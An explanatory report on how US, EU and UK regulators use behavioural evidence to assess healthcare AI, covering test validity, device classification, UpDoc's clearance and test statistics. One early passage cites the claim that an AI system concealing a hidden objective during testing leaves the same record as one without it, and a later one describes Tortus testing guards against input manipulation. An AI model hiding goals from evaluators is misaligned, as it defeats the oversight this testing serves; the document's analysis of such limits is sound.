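# Audit and certification of AI in healthcare and social care: what regulators expect from behavioural evidence

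## What behavioural evidence is and who asks for it

Behavioural evidence is a record of what an AI system does in response to inputs, whether in a test or in ordinary use. Examples include a score on exam questions, a doctor's grades for a batch of chatbot replies, the results of a supervised trial on a ward, and the error log from a year of live use. AI systems in healthcare and social care read scans, draft consultation notes and advise people about their symptoms. Regulators and buyers rely heavily on behavioural evidence when they decide whether such a system is safe enough.

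Behavioural evidence is one of several kinds that a regulator could ask for. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts evidence by what an outside examiner gets to see. With black-box access, the examiner chooses inputs and reads outputs, which yields behavioural evidence. With white-box access, the examiner can inspect the numbers that make up the model and the activity inside it as it processes an input. Outside-the-box access provides documents about how the maker built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data and the findings of in-house tests. These documents can be evidence of design (what the product consists of) or of process (how the maker works). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is interested in both. Its discussion document *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*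 (2024) lists design details that could help its reviewers, including the instructions built into the product and the data that the maker used to adapt the model. Device makers must also run a quality management system, which provides process evidence.

Behaviour has advantages as evidence. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it lets them attribute an observed output to the system with certainty, run the same test on products built very differently, and do so without seeing the maker's trade secrets. Testing can also reveal what paperwork hides. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports a full self-certification cycle for a facial emotion recognition system, in which technical testing exposed reliability problems that documentation alone could miss.

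Casper and colleagues, by contrast, stress that an examiner with only inputs and outputs cannot study the parts of a system separately, and sees only the behaviour that the chosen questions provoke. Cen and Alur accept much of this, and add that black-box tests cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. How much these limits matter depends on the claim being tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, think behavioural tests are often adequate for showing that a system has a capability or for putting bounds on its bias. They think the tests cannot adequately show that a system has no hidden objective, because a system that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a system that never had one. Most claims about health products, such as "detects this cancer in nine cases out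 of ten", belong to the first group, which is easier to test.

### Authorisation, certification, accreditation and audit

A brochure that calls a health product "approved" or "certified" may mean any of four things.

Authorisation is a government body's permission to sell or use a product. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are in radiology, cardiology and neurology. For most devices, the manufacturer obtained authorisation by showing that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

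Certification is a written statement, from a body independent of the maker, that a product or process meets published requirements. Where the United States relies on authorisation, the European Union relies on certification. There, a company whose software flags strokes on brain scans submits its technical file to a private assessor, and the resulting certificate lets the company put a CE mark on the software and sell it.

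Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to do a certain kind of work. The Joint Commission, a private non-profit, accredits American hospitals after its surveyors inspect them. A hospital's accreditation does not mean that anyone tested the AI in its radiology department.

Cen and Alur define an audit as a systematic assessment of an organisation, system or process, usually against criteria set in advance. For example, a hospital audits its ambient scribe (software that listens to a consultation and writes the record) when it compares 200 of the scribe's draft notes with the recordings. An audit may support a certificate or an authorisation, but it can also end in an internal memo. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not. They list European device assessors as third parties,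 although the device's maker chooses and pays them.

### The bodies that ask

Six bodies or groups of bodies recur in the three jurisdictions.

- The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States, software included. As the Congressional Research Service notes, its authority stops at software that meets the legal definition of a device.
- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates all medicines and medical devices in the United Kingdom. Private "approved bodies" assess the higher-risk devices for the British market.
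- EU notified bodies are private organisations that member states designate to assess devices. Under the EU's AI Act they also assess some high-risk AI systems, while makers assess others themselves.
- NHS England leads the health service in England and sets safety and data standards for the digital products that its hospitals and surgeries use. It also builds products: a tool for summarising patient discharges went through the MHRA's test programme in 2025–26.
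- The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects and rates providers of health and adult social care in England, from hospitals to care homes. It judges the provider and does not approve products.
- US hospital accreditors, of which the Joint Commission is the best known, inspect hospitals against their own standards. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts accreditation from approved bodies as proof that a hospital meets its conditions.

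The FDA, the MHRA and the notified bodies examine products, while the others mostly examine the organisations that use them. This division leaves a gap for products that are not medical devices. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which describes a year of trials with seven AI products, states that such products lie outside the agency's remit, so the hospital or care home that buys one may be the only organisation that ever asks how it behaves.

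### Why language models are hard to test

Most of the products that now trouble regulators contain a large language model, a program that continues text. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the program is good at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of writing. In use, the program assigns a probability to every possible next fragment based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A chatbot's answer continues a text that begins with the maker's instructions and the user's question. Health companies seldom train such a model from scratch. They build on a general-purpose model, called a foundation model, usually from another company.

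A program that estimates kidney function from a patient's age, sex and blood creatinine applies a formula, so each set of inputs has one correct output and a tester with the formula can check any result. A questionnaire of 20 yes-or-no items allows only 1,048,576 combinations of answers, and a computer could run them all overnight. If patients can type freely, however, 50 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10<sup>200</sup> different messages. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. The FDA accepts that evaluating every conceivable input would be unreasonable, and adds that a slight change of phrasing can change the answer.

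The outputs are also hard to check. The program picks among probable continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones, so the same question can get different answers at different times. Several differently worded replies may all be right, and a mostly correct reply may contain one dangerous sentence. Some replies will contain hallucinations, which are false statements that read as smoothly as true ones. A computer therefore cannot simply compare replies with an answer key, and someone has to judge each one.

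Regulators have traditionally tested a representative sample of inputs and outputs. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices, which produce new text or images. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as conceding that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for such testing to be practical. The discussion paper suggests a different approach, modelled loosely on how clinicians are examined, though the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it is neither guidance nor a statement of what evidence makers must supply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative devices as of June 2026, so there is little precedent to follow.

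### From 950 passes to a claim of safety

Suppose a company sells a symptom checker. Users describe what is wrong, and the program advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor soon or stay at home. Clinicians write 1,000 test cases and agree on the right advice for each. The program gets 950 right, and the company announces that its product is safe for adults deciding whether to seek care.

Going from the score to the announcement requires four assumptions: that the measurement is sound, that the tested cases represent all cases, that the system behaves with real users as it did under test, and that it stays the same afterwards. Any one of these can be false even if the other three are true.

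If a program is scored as passing 950 of 1,000 test cases, but the graders passed 30 replies that they should have failed, the true score is 920. Because a program's answers can vary from run to run, a single run cannot distinguish a product that always fails the same 50 cases from one that fails any given case one time in twenty. The second product, asked the same question ten times, has about a 40% chance of giving at least one wrong answer. The score also doesn't show how serious the errors are. Telling 50 people with heart attacks to rest is far more dangerous than sending 50 people with colds to a doctor, but both count as 50 errors. Experts in the MHRA's programme favoured combining the frequency of errors with their severity over any single precision figure.

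The cases also need construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) applies the idea to medical benchmarks, the reusable test sets on which developers compare models. A program might do well by recognising textbook phrasing, with little of the skill needed to sort real patients. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that gaps in construct validity were common.

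A test score is evidence about untested cases only if the tested cases resemble them. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) gives the statistical conditions: the test items form a representative sample of some population, they are independent of the system under test, and there are enough of them. The independence condition fails if the cases were in the model's training data. A failure of representativeness is harder to notice. Suppose a program is tested on 1,000 cases. It gets 882 of the 900 cases describing adults with one complaint right (98%), but only 68 of the 100 describing frail people over 80 with several illnesses. Its overall score is 95%, but if half the real users belong to the second group, the expected score falls to 83%.

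Testing can miss rare errors even when the sample is well chosen. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn cases produced an invented drug dose, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the usual statistical bound. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that reasoning from observed results depends on how well the tests cover the conditions of use, and cannot guarantee future behaviour.

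Another difficulty is that real users may leave out details that a test case includes. A clinician's test case might read "58-year-old man, crushing chest pain for 40 minutes, spreading to the left arm", while the man himself might type "chest feels tight, prob ate too fast". A test of complete, tidy cases doesn't measure whether the program can draw out the missing details, or whether he will read the advice and act on it. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, offers some evidence that the difference matters. It cites medical work in which high scores on exam-style tests did not predict performance on real clinical records.

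In the MHRA's programme, Tortus, a company that makes an ambient scribe, tested two safety mechanisms, first in a virtual environment and then in shadow deployment on live cases. One removed hallucinated content and worked in both settings. The other blocked attempts to manipulate the system through its inputs. It reduced the scribe's drift outside its intended purpose in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in live use, because the real users were not trying to manipulate the system. This was the company's own study of one product, so it provides little evidence of how often virtual and live results differ.

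Last, the product on sale has to remain the one that was tested. If the supplier of the foundation model replaces it with a newer version in spring, the symptom checker keeps its name and screens, but the figure of 950 now describes a product that is no longer on sale. Lee and colleagues point out that such updates can happen without notice and outside the application owner's control. Under long-standing FDA guidance, a maker that builds on another company's software is still responsible for the safety of the device, even though it has given up control over that software's life cycle.

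Device rules mostly date from a time when products did not change. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an advisory body that the MHRA set up, published its proposals for new British rules. They include staged authorisation, under which new models would first work under close supervision, and continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in use. The government has promised a response. Meanwhile, the symptom checker's maker can rerun its 1,000 cases after every update it is told about, which takes little effort and is worth doing.

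## Which systems must supply evidence, and how much

The symptom checker's intended purpose mostly determines whether anyone can require its maker to run the 1,000 cases. The intended purpose is what the maker says the product is for, who it is for and in what setting. Suppose the company sells the same program under three descriptions. As a diary for noting how you feel, it is probably wellness software, and no device regulator will ask for evidence. As a tool that helps doctors weigh up possible diagnoses, it may fit an American exemption. As a service that tells adults with chest pain whether to call an ambulance, it is a medical device in all three jurisdictions. The required evidence therefore ranges from none to a full regulatory submission, even though the program makes the same mistakes under each description.

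### The American definition and its exemptions

In the United States, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Congress narrowed this definition for software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act excluded software for administering a health facility, keeping electronic patient records, moving or displaying certain data, or encouraging a healthy lifestyle with no link to disease.

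Congress also took out some clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a patient's care. A product qualifies only if it meets four criteria, the subject of Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's review:

- The product does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
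- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

A tool that reads scans falls outside the exemption because it analyses images, however clearly its results are explained. A tool for patients falls outside it because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. The training provider CITI Program describes software for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". The requirement for independent review is harder to apply to a language model. A doctor can look up a guideline the model cites, but the model's stated reasons are also generated text and may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

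On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its guidance on both decision support and wellness products without seeking public comment, which FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The FDA had previously objected to decision-support software that gives a clinician a single recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency will now exercise enforcement discretion where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. This means the FDA chooses not to enforce a requirement, but the product may still legally be a device, and the agency can change its position without an act of Congress.

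The wellness guidance matters most for watches, rings and other wearables. McGuireWoods' *Signaling More Flexibility, FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify for General Wellness* explains that a wearable's estimates of blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose can now count as wellness outputs if the maker intends them solely for wellness and the product is low-risk. If the same glucose estimate were offered to someone with diabetes for setting an insulin dose, the product would be a medical device. Some generative features also stay outside FDA review. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, Dexcom added a feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 that turns users' readings into personal wellness advice, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the publication that most generative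 tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

The exemptions therefore depend more on what a maker claims about a product than on how dangerous the product is. The clearest case is general-purpose chatbots, which the FDA does not review because their makers do not sell them as medical products, even though many people ask them for medical advice.

### Three routes to market

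A product that does count as a device falls into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk). The class largely determines what the maker must prove before selling it. Many Class I devices need no review before sale. For the rest there are three main routes:

- **510(k) notification**, named after a section of the statute, is the usual route for Class II. The maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, in its intended use, technology and performance.
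- **De Novo classification** is for new kinds of device of low or moderate risk. With no predicate to lean on, the maker has to show directly that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA then sets requirements for that kind of device, which later makers must also meet.
- **Premarket approval** is for Class III. The maker has to supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

Most AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, where laboratory and software tests alone are often enough. A company can therefore avoid a clinical trial by choosing a suitable predicate, the already marketed device to which it compares its own. The first De Novo decision on a generative device would set the requirements for the products that follow.

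Since December 2025, the FDA's TEMPO pilot has given a few companies another route to market. Makers of certain digital health devices can ask for enforcement discretion before they have authorisation, as Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* describes. Limbic is taking part with Unpacked, a voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to Medicare patients with depression, under the supervision of licensed clinicians. Unpacked is on sale without FDA authorisation (Giese, 2026, *Early Lessons on What It Takes*). Limbic will gather data on outcomes and safety during the pilot, which is expected to help with an eventual application, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*. Much of the evidence therefore comes after patients have started using the product, which reverses the usual order.

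### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

Public accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service reported on 10 June 2026 that it had not. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that on 25 June the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first software device with patient-facing large language models. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, published *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) the same day. But after the FDA released its discussion paper in August, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had still not authorised a generative AI device.

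In a letter of 23 December 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, as a Class II device (K253281). Its common name is "drug dose calculator", but the FDA filed it under a regulation for lung-function calculators. A clinician first enters a treatment plan that sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking to the "UpDoc Agent". A separate part of the software, the Clinical Service, appears to apply the clinician's rules and work out the next dose. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

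The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator without the voice and chat functions. The company did no clinical testing but supplied software tests, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The FDA also agreed in advance to certain kinds of future change. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, any such change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

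Neither FDA document mentions a language model, as Innolitics concedes. In June, Innolitics was also unsure whether UpDoc's announcement concerned K253281 or a newer clearance. It bases its case for a language model on UpDoc's statements and patents and on press reports from 2024. These sources make it likely that a language model runs the conversation, but they do not show that the FDA assessed one.

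On the public record, the FDA has cleared a device that sets doses by fixed rules and has a conversational front end, which its maker says uses language models. The agency has not authorised any device in which a generative model produces the diagnosis or treatment advice. The spokesperson's answer is consistent with the clearance if the FDA counts a device as generative only when the model produces the diagnosis or advice, but the FDA has not published such a test.

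Innolitics notes that, even with fixed rules, the main danger in a design like this is that the conversational layer extracts the wrong facts. If a patient says "one-eighteen" and the software records 180, the rules will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong number. The default cap of 20% on any one dose change would limit the harm. The public summaries do not include the rate of such mistakes, which is the behavioural evidence a clinician would most want to see.

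### The FDA's two-axis grid

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested a more direct way to decide how much evidence a generative AI product needs. It would place each function of the product on a grid according to how independently the function acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving non-directive information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. Consequences range from limited to severe.

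Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports several of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy sits low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital and advising on a change of insulin dose both sit high, even though the software only gives advice. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat sits lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

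These examples make it possible to place four products, at least roughly.

| Product | How independently it acts | How bad a wrong output could be |
|---|---|---|
| Tortus's ambient scribe | Non-directive: it drafts a note for a clinician to check | Usually limited, but severe if the note omits a drug allergy |
| The symptom checker | Directs action: it tells users where to seek care | Severe: someone having a heart attack may stay at home |
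| UpDoc | Directs action: it tells patients how much insulin to take | Severe: too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar |
| Limbic's Unpacked | Acts under supervision: it delivers therapy sessions | Limited, in Giese's view, because Limbic excludes high-risk patients |

Unpacked's placement shows how much can depend on a product's exclusions. Limbic excludes frail patients over 80 and people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders. Giese thinks the consequences might rise from limited to moderate without these exclusions. But depression can worsen during treatment, and a caller who becomes suicidal in the third week is someone the exclusions were meant to keep out. The placement therefore depends on how well the screening and the clinicians' supervision work.

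Several of the FDA's refinements make it harder for a company to argue for a lower position on the grid. The agency treats directiveness as a matter of degree, and an output can direct action without using words like "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it any less directive, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for professionals, because patients may be less able to spot a bad answer. The FDA is also concerned about conversations that begin with general information and gradually become instructions. Excessive caution also counts as an error, because a symptom checker that sends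 everyone to hospital causes anxiety, wastes resources and leads people to ignore its advice.

Lenz compares the grid to the standard method of device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, independence stands in for probability, because a wrong output is more likely to do harm when nobody checks it. Neither axis measures how often the product is wrong. The evidence is meant to show this, and the grid would help to decide how much evidence a maker must gather, including which benchmarks the product must pass and how much testing it needs in clinics.

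The FDA's grid does not yet settle any regulatory question. The law firm WSGR stresses that it does not establish whether a product is a device, which class it belongs to or what evidence it needs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to Classes I to III, or how much testing products in each region would need. The evidence required could be far less than a product's position on the grid suggests. By the FDA's own insulin example, the kind of advice UpDoc gives belongs high on the grid, yet UpDoc reached the market with no clinical testing because a suitable predicate existed.

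Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on the paper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks the FDA to refine them and not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition.

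### European Union

European law has no counterpart to the American exemption for decision support. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Rule 11 classifies this software mainly by the harm a bad decision could do. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It rises to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in Class I.

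For products in Class IIa or above, a notified body must assess the maker's evidence before the product goes on sale. A tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors therefore needs an outside assessment in Europe, even though it might not have to submit any evidence to the FDA. Because bad advice about chest pain can kill, the symptom checker would probably fall into Class IIb or III.

The AI Act of 2024 adds a second layer of rules. An AI system is "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess that device. In practice, this covers most AI for diagnosis and treatment. The Act also lists other uses that are high-risk whatever their status under device law, including the triage of emergency patients and decisions about access to public benefits and services.

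Articles 9 to 15 contain the main technical duties for high-risk systems, and only some of them produce behavioural evidence.

| Article | What the maker must do | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the product's life, and test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand | Process and behavioural |
| 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and examine them for bias | Design |
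| 11 | Keep technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | Design and process |
| 12 | Build the system to log events automatically | Behavioural, from live use |
| 13 | Give users instructions that state the purpose, the accuracy and the known limits | Behavioural results, as reported by the maker |
| 14 | Let people understand, override and stop the system, and help them to guard against automation bias | Design |
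| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy measures | Behavioural |

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no pass mark. What counts as appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose, so a maker that defines that purpose narrowly has less to prove. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and their delays were a large part of the argument for postponing the rules.

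The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk duties. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For the separate list of uses, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on sale by the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their makers later change the design significantly. Until August 2028, therefore, a notified body that assesses a stroke detector works mainly from the Medical Device Regulation, which covers software in general but contains little about AI specifically.

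### United Kingdom

Great Britain also sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, but under regulations from 2002, which derive from European law of the 1990s and have no equivalent of Rule 11. The class of much diagnostic software depends on whether it allows "direct diagnosis", and software that does not is often in Class I. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* explains that a device allows direct diagnosis if it makes the diagnosis independently, supplies the decisive information, or comes with a claim that it can do a clinician's diagnostic work. For a product used by the public, indicating a likely diagnosis may be enough.

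The maker of a Class I device declares that it meets the requirements, registers it with the MHRA and starts selling it, without an approved body examining the evidence first. The same software may need a notified body's certificate before it can be sold in France. Experts at the MHRA's February 2026 workshop worried that companies present Class I registration as a mark of quality. They wanted the agency to re-examine the registration process and tell buyers plainly that a device's class does not guarantee its safety.

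In guidance published in April 2025, NHS England said that an ambient scribe was probably a medical device if it used generative AI to summarise the consultation, but probably not if it only produced a transcript, which a clinician can easily check. Summarising involves choosing what to leave out, and a doctor who reads only the summary cannot see what is missing.

### When a product outgrows its stated purpose

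All of these rules assume that a maker can say what its product does. That assumption is weaker for language models, which can answer questions their makers never meant them to answer. The AI Airlock, the MHRA's test programme, worked with two companies to examine this problem. Its workshop report warns that a maker's intentions do not always determine what a language model produces, especially without guardrails (technical limits that block or redirect certain outputs).

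Tortus has declared its scribe, which records consultations, a Class I device. If the scribe also suggested what might be wrong with the patient, it would be supporting diagnosis and would probably belong in a higher class. The step can be small. For example, a doctor says "tired, pale, heavy periods", and the draft note reads "symptoms consistent with anaemia". The note now contains a diagnostic suggestion that the doctor did not make, even though the company has not changed the product's description.

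Numan, a digital healthcare provider, offers a health coach called Nu, which it presents as a wellness tool and therefore outside medical device law. It planned to let Nu explain users' own blood test results. The experts thought this could bring Nu close to the boundary of device law, because it would be interpreting one person's medical data. They thought claims to diagnose, manage or treat a condition would do the same. They had trouble saying exactly where the boundary lay, and were unsure, for instance, whether telling users they are anaemic counts as direct diagnosis when telling them they have low iron may not.

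They regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease", because the latter leaves the decision to the user. The FDA's approach looks stricter, since it is considering judging an output by its substance, whatever its wording. The British distinction is also hard to apply to a program whose answers vary from run to run. If Nu hedged in 990 conversations out of 1,000 and stated a diagnosis in the other ten, it would be a wellness tool in most of its conversations and arguably a medical device in the rest. Neither regulator has said how many such conversations are too many.

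Under British law, a product's intended purpose comes from the maker's labelling, instructions and promotional material, so its behaviour does not strictly reclassify it. Experts at a workshop argued that actual function and risk should determine whether a product is regulated, and that neither a stated intention nor a disclaimer should be enough to exempt it. The MHRA has not adopted this view as policy. Hall Render similarly advises American companies to consider realistic outputs as well as official claims when working out whether a product is a device. On this approach, a maker would need behavioural evidence before it knew which rules applied, starting with a count of how often its product strays from its intended purpose.

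It is much less clear how often products stray from their stated purpose in practice. The Tortus trials described earlier offer reasonable evidence that a scribe can do so when someone tries to manipulate it, but weak evidence that it does so in ordinary clinical use. A wellness coach is harder to keep to its stated purpose because its users have good reason to ask what is wrong with them.

The experts favoured strong guardrails, such as limiting a product to approved topics or switching off diagnostic outputs in tools that are not meant to diagnose. But they recognised that a user whom Nu refuses can put the same question to a general-purpose chatbot, which may have no such limits and whose maker does not have to give the MHRA any evidence. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. For products near the boundary, they proposed a "Disqualification Statement",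 which the MHRA would not enforce. In it, a maker would publish its reasons for thinking its product is not a device and explain how it keeps the product from becoming one.

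## Measuring a system with one fixed task

Most AI devices authorised by the FDA do one narrow job, such as marking a suspected bleed on a brain scan. Makers evaluate them much as laboratories evaluate a blood test. The maker first locks the model, so its internal numbers no longer change and the same scan always gives the same output. It then gathers a test set of cases that were not used to build or tune the model. For each case, experts who cannot see the software's output settle on a reference answer. Three radiologists might vote on every scan, or a biopsy might show whether a lump was cancer. The maker then runs the software on all the cases and compares its outputs with the reference answers.

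The comparison yields two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. The maker sets minimum values for both before the test, because afterwards it could choose values that the software had already met.

### Intervals, alarms and cut-offs

Suppose 100 scans in the test set show a bleed and the software flags 90 of them. Its sensitivity in this sample is 90%, but another 100 such scans might have given 86% or 93%. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. Here the interval runs from roughly 83% to 94%, so the software passes if the maker committed to a lower end above 80% but fails if it committed to one above 85%.

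With 900 correct out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%, but it accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. If every scan came from one hospital with new scanners, adding more scans from that hospital would narrow the interval but would not show how well the system works on older scanners elsewhere.

A clinician also wants to know how often an alarm is right. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is. If 2% of 1,000 patients have the disease, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 18 of the 20 people who have it and 98 of the 980 who don't. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are right, or about 16%. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same software would give 180 true alarms and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 69% would be right. Makers often fill half a test set with diseased cases,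 because they can then measure sensitivity with fewer patients overall. In that set 90% of alarms would be right, far more than in a hospital where the disease is rare.

Many products give a score and trigger an alarm when it exceeds a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but causes more false alarms. To compare products without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUROC does not depend on how common the disease is, a product with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms if the disease is rare.

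### Reader studies and subgroups

A radiologist normally looks at the scan as well as at the software's mark, so the software's own score does not show how well the two do together. A reader study measures this by having a group of clinicians read the same cases with and without the tool. The two readings are usually weeks apart so that the clinicians forget the first, and some clinicians start with the tool while others start without it. If 20 clinicians read 200 scans, the study has 4,000 readings for each condition, but far fewer than 4,000 independent pieces of evidence. The analysis has to allow for readings of the same scan being similarly difficult and readings by the same clinician being similarly careful.

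OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to mark likely wrist fractures on X-rays, went through a study of this kind. Twenty-four clinicians read 200 X-rays. With the software, their average sensitivity rose from about 75% to 80% and their specificity from about 89% to 91%. In a separate test on 1,000 X-rays, the software alone had a sensitivity of about 92%. The two sets of X-rays differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the clinicians disregarded some correct marks. A buyer who saw only the 92% figure would overestimate the sensitivity of clinicians using the software.

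Reader studies are also artificial. Disease is usually far more common in the cases than in normal clinical work, the readers soon notice this, and no patient is harmed if they are wrong.

A good overall score can hide a poor one for some patients, as in the symptom checker example, so regulators also ask for results by age, sex, ethnicity, scanner type and so on. These subgroup results are often too imprecise to be reassuring. If 20 of the 100 scans with a bleed came from people over 80 and the software flagged 18 of them, its sensitivity in that group is also 90%, but the confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The maker can truthfully report that it found no difference between age groups, even though it had little chance of finding one with so few scans.

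### What the FDA and European assessors ask for

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft the FDA published in January 2025, sets out the agency's expectations for AI devices. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq gives the main points on testing. Makers should test on data from sites that did not supply the training data. They should write the statistical analysis plan, including the subgroups, before they see the results. They may clean the training data but should leave the test data uncleaned, since a hospital's own data will contain blurred scans and missing values. They should also show that users can operate the device and understand its output.

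The draft also addresses confusion over the word "validation" (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). AI developers often use it for the stage at which they tune a model, but in device law it means proof that the finished product meets the needs of its intended use. If a manufacturer submitted its tuning results as validation, the score would probably be too high, because the same cases had been used to tune the model.

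The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Even a final version would contain only recommendations, which a maker need not follow if it can satisfy the agency another way.

European law requires a clinical evaluation of every medical device. In 2020, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, issued guidance that divides this evaluation into three parts for software. The example here is software that checks brain scans for a blocked artery.

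- **Valid clinical association:** the maker shows that the thing the software reports is linked to the condition. For a blocked artery and stroke, the medical literature is enough.
- **Technical performance:** the maker shows that the software reliably and accurately produces its intended output from the input, in this case that it finds the blockage in a scan.
- **Clinical performance:** the maker shows that the output is clinically relevant for the intended patients in the intended setting. Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value belong here.

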